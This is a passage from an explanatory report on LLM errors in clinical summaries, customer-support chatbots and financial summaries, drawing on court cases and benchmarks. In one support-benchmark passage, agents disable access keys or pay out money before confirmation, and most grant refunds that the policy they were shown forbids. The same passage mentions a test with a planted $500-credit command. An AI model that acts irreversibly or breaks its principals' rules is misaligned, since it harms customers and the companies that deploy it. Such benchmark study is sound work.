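But omissions are so much more common that they still account for more of the serious errors. Asgari and colleagues found 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so a hospital that tracked only hallucinations would miss most of the errors that could change a patient's care. For medical summaries, this weakens the claim by Tonmoy and colleagues that hallucination is arguably the biggest hindrance to safe use.

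### Links to the source and separate checks

One common safeguard is to link each statement to the note it came from, so that a doctor who doubts "moderate aortic stenosis" can open the cardiologist's note in seconds. MedAgentBrief drafts a summary from the admission history and the latest note, revises it using the other notes in date order, then cross-checks it and adds citations. The New York hospital and its software supplier added links after their study, and Stanford plans to add them to ChatEHR.

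*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* tested summaries with links to the underlying notes for patients with heart failure. In a pilot, physicians who relied on these summaries often reviewed charts faster and were no less accurate. However, the links help only if someone opens them and reads the notes.

A separate checking step could catch errors without a doctor having to suspect them. Stanford's method for auditing ChatEHR could run before anyone reads the summary, and the system could remove or flag whatever the record doesn't support. However, a checker that rejects true statements would create new omissions.

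Extra steps can also do harm, because errors and omissions in one step carry into the next. In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues had the model list the facts in the transcript before writing the note. Compared with an earlier set of instructions that skipped this step, hallucinations rose from 9 to 54 and omissions from 138 to 235. The New York tool summarised each note, then each day, then the changes between days, and often got the order of events wrong.

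Better instructions sometimes helped more. In another series of experiments, Asgari and colleagues told the model, among other things, to record important negative findings and to list every drug with its dose and frequency. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 61 to none and hallucinations from four to three. The researchers refined and tested these instructions on the same small set of consultations, so other patients' notes may not improve as much.

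Neither links nor a check of each statement reveals omissions. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) proposes a test in which clinicians list the key facts a summary must contain, and several models then vote on whether each fact is there. Writing such a list for every patient would take too long in daily work. The heart failure researchers instead wrote one list for the disease and had the model look for each item in the record. That protects against omitting anything on the list, but a heart failure patient may also have a problem that isn't on it.

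## The Air Canada chatbot: customer support that invents policy

A customer who doubts a support chatbot has little to check it against except the rest of the company's website, and may see no reason to look there, whereas a doctor who doubts a line in a summary can open the patient's record. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, had to decide who pays when the chatbot and the website disagree.

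Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced rates for travel after a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot, customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

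That answer was wrong, but the words "bereavement fares" in it linked to another Air Canada page with the correct rule, which did not allow requests made after the journey.

Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee put the reduced fare at about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming it afterwards. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the refund the day before flying home. In February 2023, after Moffatt had emailed the airline for weeks and sent a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still got no refund.

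### How the tribunal reasoned

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. A customer who claims this has to prove five things, and Rivers found all of them:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care. Air Canada did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The statement was untrue or misleading. The airline's own page contradicted it.
3. The company made the statement negligently. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
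4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no way to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
5. The customer lost money as a result. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just part of the website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page, but did not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.

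Air Canada's third defence relied on its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but failed because the airline never gave the tribunal the relevant text. A company that produced a clear contract term might do better in a future case.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02. By his own figures the damages should have been C$670.88, but he made two C$10 errors in adding up the fares, both in the airline's favour.

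Rivers noted that Air Canada had given no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision doesn't establish what technology it used. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many support chatbots picked from replies that employees had written in advance. If this was one of them, a person wrote the wrong rule and no language model hallucinated it. Later articles, including PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), still treat the case as a hallucination. Moffatt's case is therefore weak evidence about LLMs, though it is good evidence of what a false policy can cost a customer.

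### A login rule and a city's legal advice

The technology is clearer in a case from April 2025. Users of Cursor, an AI coding tool then made by the startup Anysphere, found that the software logged them out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that customers who asked why got an email from "Sam" describing the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the supposed rule as "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

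Sam was an AI bot, and Cursor had no such rule. Michael Truell, a co-founder, said so on Reddit and apologised for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that he attributed the logouts to a session management bug, a fault in how the software tracks who is logged in. By then some users had reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Others complained that the company had let them think Sam was a person.

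New York City's chatbot, launched in autumn 2023 to help business owners find local rules, misstated the law rather than inventing company policy. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts what reporters found when they tested it in 2024. The chatbot's answers allowed employers to take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords to turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and shops to refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also got the minimum wage wrong.

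Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot* that the city left the chatbot running. Officials improved some answers, added a warning not to use them as legal or professional advice, and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. A tool for explaining business rules is of little use to shopkeepers who are told not to rely on its explanations. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings. Building its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

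### Why a bot fills a gap with a typical rule

No company's written policy covers every question customers ask. Cursor's help pages could not have explained the logouts, because the logouts were a fault. If Sam used RAG, a search would have returned related passages about logging in, subscriptions or security. The prompt would then have contained those passages and a customer's question about why they had been logged out.

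Many software and streaming companies limit the number of devices per subscription, so a device limit is a likely continuation of such a prompt. Published support replies seldom read "we have no rule about this, and it may be a bug". This explanation is inferred from how models work, because Sam's instructions and documents aren't known, but the same process puts a blood test under the heading "plan" in a clinical note.

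*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) created such gaps on purpose. Seven AI models each built a support agent from a fictional technology company's documents, and the researchers tested the agents on simulated customers. In one version of the documents, they deleted the clause naming the team responsible for exporting audit logs. A correct agent would have left the team field unchanged or passed the customer to a person.

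Agents from six of the seven builders failed every one of these tickets. Instead of abstaining, they sent the request to a team called Eng Platform, which was mentioned only in an old note marked as no longer applicable, and assured the customer that it had gone there. Across all the tickets, deleting clauses from two rules lowered the pass rate by a median of 15 percentage points, much more than splitting the rules across several pages did. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model of 2026, and other models may behave differently.

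Customers have difficulty noticing when a chatbot invents a policy. An employee can look up the policy or ask a colleague, but a customer usually writes to support because she doesn't know the rule. PYMNTS also points out that an invented policy looks real when it comes through an official channel.

Cursor's users had even less reason to be suspicious, because the false rule explained something that had happened to them. If they tested the rule by logging in on a second device, the software would have logged them out, as Sam's email implied.

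### Court rulings on chatbot statements

A small-claims tribunal decided Moffatt's case, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, a German appeal court, has since reached a similar result after a hearing on 12 May 2026. The company in that case described its chatbot as an AI system that works by calculating probabilities. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, has published the judgment.

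The defendant was a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025, its chatbot answered three questions about their qualifications and offered an appointment at the end of each answer. It described the doctors first as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, and finally in aesthetic treatments. Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the second and third titles do not exist in Germany.

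The company said that the chatbot drew only on its website and its list of common questions, and both sides agreed that these contained nothing false about the two men. But the website had advertised that other doctors at the clinic held the surgical title, including some who had since left. A search could have found that passage, and the model could then have attached the title to the wrong doctors. The first question also contained the title, so the model could have made the error just by repeating a false premise. The judges did not need to decide which happened.

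The Hamm judges held that the chatbot's answers were the company's own commercial conduct. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had earlier ruled that a company acts commercially when its software assembles a contract for a customer without human help, and the judges saw no important difference. It did not matter that nobody could trace how the chatbot reached a particular answer, because the company had decided to use it and could control it. The company showed this control after the complaint, when it stopped the false claims by adding an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist.

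The company also argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' correct profiles anyway. It lost on every claim, and the judges ordered it to stop making the statements or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, concludes that accurate source material does not protect a company whose chatbot departs from it. The judgment was not yet final when he wrote, because the judges had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

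DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reads the Hamm and Air Canada decisions together as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to a chatbot's statements as to fixed text on a website. Two other German rulings point the same way, though they concern false statements about outsiders and not advice to customers:

- A Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false claim that an association received government money, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).
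- In June 2026 a court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, report that it rejected the defence that users can check for themselves.

A Chinese court ruled the other way. In 2025 a man named Liang asked an AI developer's chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it repeated the claim and promised him compensation. *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) reports that Liang lost his case in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which treated the chatbot's output as a service, not as a product with independent liability.

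The two lines of cases conflict less than they seem to, because Air Canada knows its refund rules and can check its chatbot's answers against them, while the developer of a general chatbot cannot do the same for every university in China. But the Google ruling also concerned general information, so this difference does not explain all the results, and courts in different countries may simply disagree.

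### Summaries of support calls

Support departments also use LLMs to summarise finished conversations for the next agent on the case, which is the support use that Tonmoy and colleagues mention.

In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024), Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad had two linguists mark every unsupported passage in language models' summaries of everyday conversations. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one, whereas earlier research had found errors in under 5% of an older GPT model's summaries of news articles.

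The most distinctive fault was what the researchers call circumstantial inference, in which the model presents a likely conclusion as if somebody had said it. In one conversation, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home". The summary described Peyton as "their daughter", which may well be true, but nobody said so. Roughly 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca, were of this kind, compared with 1% for BART, an older summarising model.

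Conversations are prone to this error because people leave out what they both know. A parent and child, for example, never need to explain who everybody is, as a newspaper article usually does. The model fills in the missing facts with ones that are typical of similar conversations.

Suppose a woman calls her broadband company because her monthly bill has risen from £30 to £42. The agent explains that her introductory discount ended in March. She sighs and says her sister pays £28 elsewhere. She asks for a copy of the bill by email, says she will think about it and hangs up. The summary has four lines:

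| Line in the summary | What happened in the call |
|---|---|
| Introductory discount ended in March. | The agent said this. |
| Customer is unhappy about the increase. | She never said so, but few listeners would disagree. |
| Customer plans to move to her sister's provider. | She said only that she would think about it. |
| Agent offered a loyalty discount; customer declined. | Nobody mentioned a loyalty discount, though agents often offer one in such calls. |

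The second line is a harmless and probably useful inference. The third is a circumstantial inference that might benefit the customer, if the company calls her with a better price. The fourth could cost her money, because the next agent may not offer a discount she appears to have refused. The summary also omits the copy of the bill, so nobody sends it. She can complain about the missing bill, but she will never see the false line about the discount.

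Ferracane and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 on casual chats, so their rates don't describe current call-centre products. But newer products still make this kind of error. In Fox and colleagues' 2026 tests of AI scribes, one note recorded a doctor's question about aspirin as advice the doctor had given, which is effectively a circumstantial inference.

### How well support agents follow written policy

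Many support bots can now change a booking or pay a refund as well as answer questions, and developers test whether they follow the company's rules when they do. The best-known test, tau-bench, has several versions. A second model plays the customer, and the bot being tested has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that the bot must refuse requests the policy forbids and carry out others correctly. It passes only if the database ends up in the right state and its replies meet set conditions.

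Scores from the original test need careful interpretation. For *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the test into Japanese and found that about a tenth of its airline and retail tasks were faulty. In some, for example, the customer's instructions didn't specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent had to guess. The scoring also left out attempts in which a model repeatedly returned nothing or a garbled command. When Yano and colleagues counted those attempts as failures, the small model Qwen3.5-4B's score on the airline tasks fell from 93.3% to 28.7%, while strong models' scores changed little.

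Some recent models do well on this kind of test, but scores vary widely between models. In J-tau, Claude Fable 5 had the highest overall score among commercial models. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on customer-service cases with a written policy and varied the customer's personality. Gemini 3.8 scored 94 out of 100 and MiniMax M3 scored 23.

Banking support is much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 tasks for a fictional bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The average task requires about 19 of the documents and nearly ten actions. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it. The best model in March 2026 completed 25.5% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which runs the same kind of test on newer models,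 had a top score of 51.3% at the start of December.

| Test | Highest-scoring model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Yano and colleagues, airline | Claude Fable 5 | 90.7 |
| Yano and colleagues, retail | Qwen3.5-397B | 85.1 |
| Yano and colleagues, telecom | Claude Fable 5 | 99.4 |
| Deng and colleagues, customer service | Gemini 3.8 | 94.2 |
| Artificial Analysis, banking | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3 |

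Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty in the banking tasks. When Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents each task required, the best score rose only to 39.7%. The models still had to apply rules that depended on one another and on the state of the account.

The researchers also measured how often an agent completes the same task four times out of four. If every task had a 25.5% chance of success each time, that would happen in

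0.255⁴ ≈ 0.004

or 0.4% of tasks. The best observed figure was 13.4%. So the agents handled some tasks dependably and nearly always failed others. A bank could take advantage of this by finding out which requests are dependable and sending the rest to staff.

These tests measure invented policy only indirectly. An agent can fail a task by skipping a step, without stating anything false. Devanathan and colleagues found that most failures occurred even though the agent already had the rule it needed, often because it guessed a detail or closed the ticket when it should have asked a question. An agent could also invent a rule in conversation and still leave the database correct.

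### Cheap and reversible errors

Most support errors arguably do little harm and are cheap to fix, since the company can correct a wrong delivery date or refund a small sum. Moffatt's case partly supports this. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a year and gets 1% of them wrong, and one error in a hundred costs a customer what Moffatt lost. Those 100 customers would lose about C$65,000 in total, which is perhaps one employee's salary, so a company could pay every claim and still save money.

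Moffatt got the money back only after 15 months, an offer of a C$200 coupon and a legal claim. Moffatt had decided to fly because of the chatbot's answer and might otherwise have stayed at home, and a refund could not undo the trip. Many people in the same position would have given up over a few hundred dollars, or would have had no screenshot as evidence.

An error can be reversed only if somebody discovers it. The Air Canada chatbot promised too much, so its mistake surfaced as soon as the airline refused to pay. Cursor's chatbot, Sam, invented a restriction, and a customer who believes a false restriction obeys it, buys a second subscription or leaves, none of which exposes the error. Cursor's users found out because they compared their experiences in public, where a founder was reading. If a bank's chatbot wrongly tells one customer that she can't dispute a charge, she may never learn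 otherwise.

In New York, the chatbot's advice put people at risk who had not asked for it. A waiter whose employer kept part of his tips, or a tenant turned away over a housing voucher, would not have seen the chatbot's answer and could not have questioned it. The Markup does not name any business that followed the advice, so this harm is possible but unconfirmed. It would have been hard to trace, because a landlord has no reason to tell a rejected tenant that he relied on a chatbot.

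The reply is weakest for agents that can take actions. In Devanathan and colleagues' tests, agents disabled customers' access keys or paid out money in their first response, before the customer had confirmed the details. The pass rate was 66% with plain, cooperative customers, and less than half that with customers who made a mistake and corrected it a moment later. The researchers gave different customers different tickets, so harder tasks may explain some of the difference. No agent obeyed a planted command to issue a $500 credit, but when ineligible customers politely asked for an exception, roughly nine in ten agents paid, even though they had been shown the rule.

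Most of the agents that refused had to work through a checklist of conditions before they could pay. A company can build in such checks, ask customers to confirm before the software does anything permanent, and send employees any questions that its policy doesn't cover. Each question an employee handles reduces the staff time that the chatbot saves.

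## Gap's quarterly results: financial summaries with wrong figures

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot like ChatGPT. Its demonstration included a summary of the latest quarterly results from Gap, the clothing company, and several of the figures were wrong. Dmitri Brereton, an independent search researcher, pointed out the errors the following week in a blog post, which is reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). Listed companies publish their results, so an investor who doubts a summary can check each figure against the original.

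By Brereton's account, nobody had noticed the mistakes until then. Even he wasn't looking for errors at first, according to South West Times' *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*. Gordon (2023) noted in Fortune that a single mistake of this kind in Google's demonstration of a rival chatbot had just wiped billions of dollars off Google's market value.

### Bing's figures beside Gap's own

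The results covered the three months to 29 October 2022 and included two unusual items. Gap wrote off $53 million, mainly unsold stock, when it ended its Yeezy Gap clothing line, and it gained $83 million by selling a distribution centre in Britain. Like many companies, Gap published both "reported" figures, which include such items, and "adjusted" figures, which leave them out (Gap Inc., 2022).

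Gross margin is the share of sales left after subtracting the cost of the goods and, in Gap's case, the cost of its shops' premises. Operating margin also subtracts other running costs. Earnings per share is profit divided by the number of shares.

| Item | Bing's summary | Gap's release |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | $4.04 billion, up 2% |
| Adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% (reported: 37.4%) |
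| Adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% (reported: 4.6%) |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 (reported: $0.77) |
| Sales forecast | Full-year growth in the low double digits | Fourth quarter could be down by a mid-single-digit percentage |
| Full-year operating margin forecast | About 7% | None |
| Full-year earnings per share forecast | $1.60 to $1.75 | None |

The 37.4% is a real figure, but the summary wrongly described it as adjusted. The 5.9% and the $0.42 appear nowhere in the release, even in the tables at the back. A reader could discover in seconds that the 5.9% was invented by searching the document for it, but a search for "37.4%" would find a match, and the reader would have to check the surrounding text to notice the error.

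Reported and adjusted figures are easy to confuse. Bing also wrote that merchandise margin, a part of gross margin, had fallen by 370 basis points, or 3.7 percentage points. Brereton wrote that the adjusted fall was actually 480 basis points, but Gap gives 480 as the reported fall and 370 as the adjusted one.

The sales forecast was implausible on arithmetic alone. Gap's sales were $16.7 billion in the previous financial year and $11.4 billion in the first nine months of the forecast year. To grow by 10% over the year, it would have needed sales of about $7.0 billion in the last quarter, compared with roughly $4.5 billion a year earlier. Sales for the year fell by 6%, according to Gap Inc. (2023).

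Bing then compared Gap with Lululemon, another clothing company, and got several of Lululemon's figures wrong too. It gave a gross margin of 58.7% instead of 55.9%, and earnings per share of $1.65 instead of $2.00. An investor could have compared the two companies using a table in which most of the profit figures for both were wrong.

It isn't clear from Microsoft's demonstration what produced each number, but almost any percentage reads fluently after "operating margin of". Brereton judged only one sentence entirely correct, the one about net sales, and it copied Gap's own sentence almost word for word. The technology is now nearly four years old, and current models copy figures far more reliably.

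### One question with several right answers

Better copying would not settle which figure a user wants. Suppose an analyst asks an LLM, "What was Gap's operating margin?" Gap's releases support at least six answers:

| Period | Reported | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| Third quarter of 2022 | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Full year 2022 | −0.4% | 0.0% |

The prompt doesn't specify whether it means the quarter or the year. If the analyst wants the figure for the year and the model answers 4.6%, she will think Gap was making money when it was making a small loss. The number is real, and she can find it in Gap's release, but it covers only one quarter.

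Between the third quarters of 2021 and 2022, Gap's margin rose from 3.9% to 4.6% on reported figures but fell from 4.3% to 3.9% on adjusted ones. If a model compared the reported figure for 2021 with the adjusted figure for 2022, its summary would show no change, because both are 3.9%.

Comparing companies is also difficult because, as Gap warns in its release, adjusted measures have no standard meaning and may differ from other companies' measures with similar names. Even if a model copied Gap's and Lululemon's adjusted margins perfectly, the two figures might measure different things.

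*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "frame collapse" for when a model commits to one reading of an ambiguous question without establishing or stating that reading. The paper distinguishes this from hallucination because the figure is real. Under the slightly different definition used here, calling 37.4% the adjusted gross margin is a hallucination because the statement is false. Answering "4.6%" without naming the period is misleading but true of one period, so a count of hallucinations would miss it.

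Tonmoy and colleagues list ambiguous prompts as a cause of hallucination. In finance, ambiguity often causes a different error, which can cost an investor just as much.

### Whether models notice that a question is ambiguous

Yadav and colleagues, who work at the financial technology company TIFIN, tested models on questions about Indian mutual funds. These funds come in two plans, Direct and Regular, which hold the same investments but charge different fees, so a question about a fund's "return" is ambiguous unless it names the plan. Over the same three years, one large fund's Direct plan returned 14.72% a year and its Regular plan 13.97%, a difference of about 29,300 rupees on an investment of a million rupees.

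One experiment gave three older models a single figure with a vague name. GPT-4.1 was asked for the net inflow into equity funds (the money investors put in minus the money they took out) and was given a record that listed "growth" as 84955. It answered that the net inflow was 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). That figure was the change in the funds' total assets, which also rise when share prices rise. The true net inflow was 29,329 crore, about a third as much.

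When the only figure provided was not the one the question asked for, the three models gave wrong answers 96 times out of 126. When they received all the candidate figures with clear labels, they were wrong only seven times. The instruction to use data if it was provided may have discouraged them from objecting. Still, the models asked the user a question in only one of the 162 answers based on a single vague record.

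Newer models varied widely. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong on 38 of the same 126 tests and mostly pointed out the problem or asked. Gemini 3.8 Flash and three small models were each wrong on 99 to 113.

The error can reverse an investment decision. One question was whether a category of funds had beaten the Nifty 50, an index of large Indian companies. The funds had returned 8.2%, the record listed the index's return without dividends as 7.6%, and all nine answers were yes. India's regulator requires funds to be compared with the version of the index that includes dividends, which had returned 8.9%.

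In a second experiment, eleven current models received the figures for both plans, correctly labelled. When a question didn't specify the plan or way of investing, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol always stated which one a figure applied to. Across all eleven models, 149 of 713 answers failed to do so, and five models produced 140 of those. These counts exclude answers on which the two AI systems that extracted the results disagreed.

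When answers gave both plans, the layout of the table usually determined which came first. In 130 of 145 such answers, the plan in the first column came first. A hurried reader might take the first figure as the main one, although the researchers did not test this.

Tax questions also depend on facts about the investor. In one test case, a man gained 266,118 rupees on a fund after making 60,000 on shares earlier that year. He owed 26,145 rupees in tax. A model that overlooked the earlier gain would answer 18,345, and one that applied the rule in force before July 2024 would answer 23,516. Weaker models tended to assume a typical investor or an old rule, while the newest ones looked up the facts without prompting. Old rules are probably common in training data, so these assumptions partly reflect the same bias towards frequent patterns that affects some answers about law.

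The researchers deliberately chose weak models for the tax cases and awkward records for the first experiment. Their results show how such errors arise, but not how often an ordinary investor would encounter one.

*FinInteract* (Wang and Kwok, 2026) tests whether AI agents searching company filings ask for the missing detail when a question is ambiguous. For example, Meta's operating income was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for the part that includes Facebook and Instagram. The benchmark has 173 such questions in English and Chinese, each with a default reading and the one the user intends. Models answered more than 90% correctly when told the intended reading, but the best result was 28.9% when they had to find it out by asking.

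That difference suggests that the models could do the financial work and failed mainly at finding out what the user wanted. Accuracy in an office could differ from 28.9%, because many users there do mean the usual reading. An assistant that asked about every possible detail would be tiresome. Yadav and colleagues recommend that an assistant first use what is known about the investor, then state which basis it chose and name any alternatives that would change the answer. They recommend asking only when there is no reason to choose one basis over another. For Gap, the answer could be a single line: "4.6% as reported and 3.9% adjusted, for the third quarter of 2022".

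### Tables, signs and units

Financial statements convey a lot through headings and punctuation. The main table in Gap's release has four columns of results, for three months and nine months in each of two years. Operating income appears as 186, 153, (39) and 802. A heading shows that the amounts are in millions of dollars, and the brackets show that 39 is a loss.

Brackets can mislead even when the reader knows this. Gap's income before tax was 168, and the line for income taxes was (114). A bracketed tax is a negative one, so Gap received a benefit:

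168 − (−114) = 282

A model that ignored the brackets would calculate 168 − 114 = 54 and report Gap's net income as $54 million instead of $282 million, in a sentence that would read normally.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, measured how well models read such tables. They took sentences from the annual reports of 453 large American companies and removed one number from each sentence. The model had to restore the number using the report's tables, the sentences that introduced them, and the sentences around the missing number. This produced 2,406 test questions, with the companies' original numbers as the answers.

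| Type of item | Number of items | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one number from a table | 1,606 | 91.8% | 91.1% | 34.7% |
| Compare one measure across periods or categories | 635 | 94.0% | 90.4% | 40.9% |
| Combine two measures | 135 | 96.3% | 77.8% | 53.3% |
| Combine three or more measures | 10 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest overall accuracy, 95.6%. Its published scores for the four types imply only about 92%, so at least one of them is probably a misprint.

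Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as calculations become more complex, but the evidence is limited. Gemini did slightly better on calculations with two measures than on plain copying, and its 10% failure rate on the hardest type is one wrong answer out of ten. A smaller, hand-labelled set supports the conclusion better, though it has only eight of the hardest items. Gemini got six right, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 got three each.

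Units caused many of the errors. Gemini gave the right value in 97.8% of items but the right unit in only 93.1%. Llama 3.3-70B often gave the right digits but left out the scale, for example by writing "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting this error would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

A worked case shows how a model can calculate correctly and still be wrong. A property fund had bought 90% of a venture, which then bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. The missing number was what the fund had paid for its share. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. They had overlooked a mortgage, which a table elsewhere in the report disclosed. Gemini reasoned as follows:

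1. The table gives the parent company's 18.1% share of the mortgage as $7.2 million, so the whole mortgage is 7.2 ÷ 0.181, or about $39.7 million.
2. The buyers therefore put in 62.1 − 39.7 = $22.4 million of their own money.
3. The fund's 90% of that is $20.2 million, the number in the report.

Even this answer was partly luck. The mortgage in the first step rounds to $39.8 million, which would have led to $20.1 million. In a long calculation, a small difference in rounding can make the last digit wrong.

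These models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers kept only items that three leading models had all judged answerable, and they told the tested models whether to give a percentage or an amount. The test therefore leaves out most of the ambiguity an analyst would face. It also gives every model the correct report.

### Finding the right filing

A model usually has to find a document before summarizing it. Gap's financial year 2022 ended on 28 January 2023, and the annual report it filed in March 2022 covers the year before. A search for "Gap annual report 2022" could easily return the wrong one. Every figure in the answer would then match a real filing but be a year out of date.

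In an early benchmark, *FinanceBench* (2023), Islam and colleagues asked several systems 150 questions about public companies and checked the answers by hand. GPT-4-Turbo with a search system answered wrongly or declined to answer on 81% of them. Putting the relevant evidence directly into the prompt improved the results, so search was a large part of the problem. The 81% includes cases where the model declined to answer, which is much safer than inventing a margin.

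Current systems do far better on harder work. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* has 927 questions of the kind that junior analysts at investment banks handle, including 450 in the private test set. The model has two hours for each task and can search company filings and the web, extract information from pages, look up share prices and use a calculator. Specialists reviewed the questions, and three other LLMs grade the answers against a list of checks. Some checks are "dealbreakers", which means that an answer missing the required fact or number scores zero.

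In the final table, from 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.9% and GPT-6 Astra 53.5%. The best score depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Best score of any model |
|---|---|
| Analysing a company's earnings | 84.8% |
| Extracting and calculating reported figures | 81.8% |
| Making adjustments to reported figures | 60.5% |
| Comparing the valuations of similar companies | 52.0% |
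| Building financial models | 34.5% |

Summarising Gap's quarter is similar to the tasks near the top of this table, where models now do well. The tasks lower down require several filings, accounting judgements and long calculations. These scores give partial credit, so Vals AI also reports how often an answer passes every check. It lists the best result as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another, so even the leading model passes every check only about half the time.

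As with the customer-service tests, an answer can lose marks for reasons other than hallucination. It may omit an insight that a skilled analyst would include, or the model may run out of time.

Progress is also hard to judge from the scores, because Vals AI keeps making the test harder. OpenAI's o3 led the first edition with 48.3%, according to The Decoder. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.37% on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, but only 51.51% on the next edition. A comparison with people would be more informative. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a vendor's guide, cites a different test in which research reports by professional analysts scored 2.84 on a four-point scale and AI reports scored 2.31.

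Vals AI designed every question to have one unambiguous answer, but this is hard to do, as one of its examples shows. American health insurers must spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan, or pay rebates. The example is about whether the insurer Centene had to pay a rebate in 2020 or 2025. An answer that passed every check began with "No", because the company as a whole had spent 86.2% and 91.9% in those years.

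The same answer later included a note that the law applies the limit to individual plans, and that Centene owed $238 million under this rule at the end of 2020 and $294 million at the end of 2025. On that reading, the answer is yes for both years. The note was helpful, but a busy reader might stop at "No" and miss it.

### Errors that reached clients

Benchmarks can't measure how many errors get past the people who use these tools. Macabacus, which sells software for preparing financial models and presentations, surveyed its users about such errors in 2026. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year.

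That headline overstates the survey's findings. The respondents were individuals, and their belief does not establish that most firms sent a client an error. Of the 62%, 46% answered "probably, but no one noticed", so about 29% of all respondents suspected an error but could not point to one. The company surveyed its 75,000 users, but Randall does not say how many replied, and people who had seen a mistake may have been more likely to respond. An "AI-generated error" could also be a broken formula or an outdated logo.

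Macabacus stands to benefit from the result, since many respondents wanted automatic checks in the tools they already use. The survey is still useful evidence that professionals don't assume their review catches everything. Only 23% of respondents worked at firms with what the company considers comprehensive safeguards, such as approved tools, accuracy checks and structured review.

Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, charged the Australian government about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises unemployed people who miss their obligations. After the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the review in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that do not exist. The review also misquoted a court judgment.

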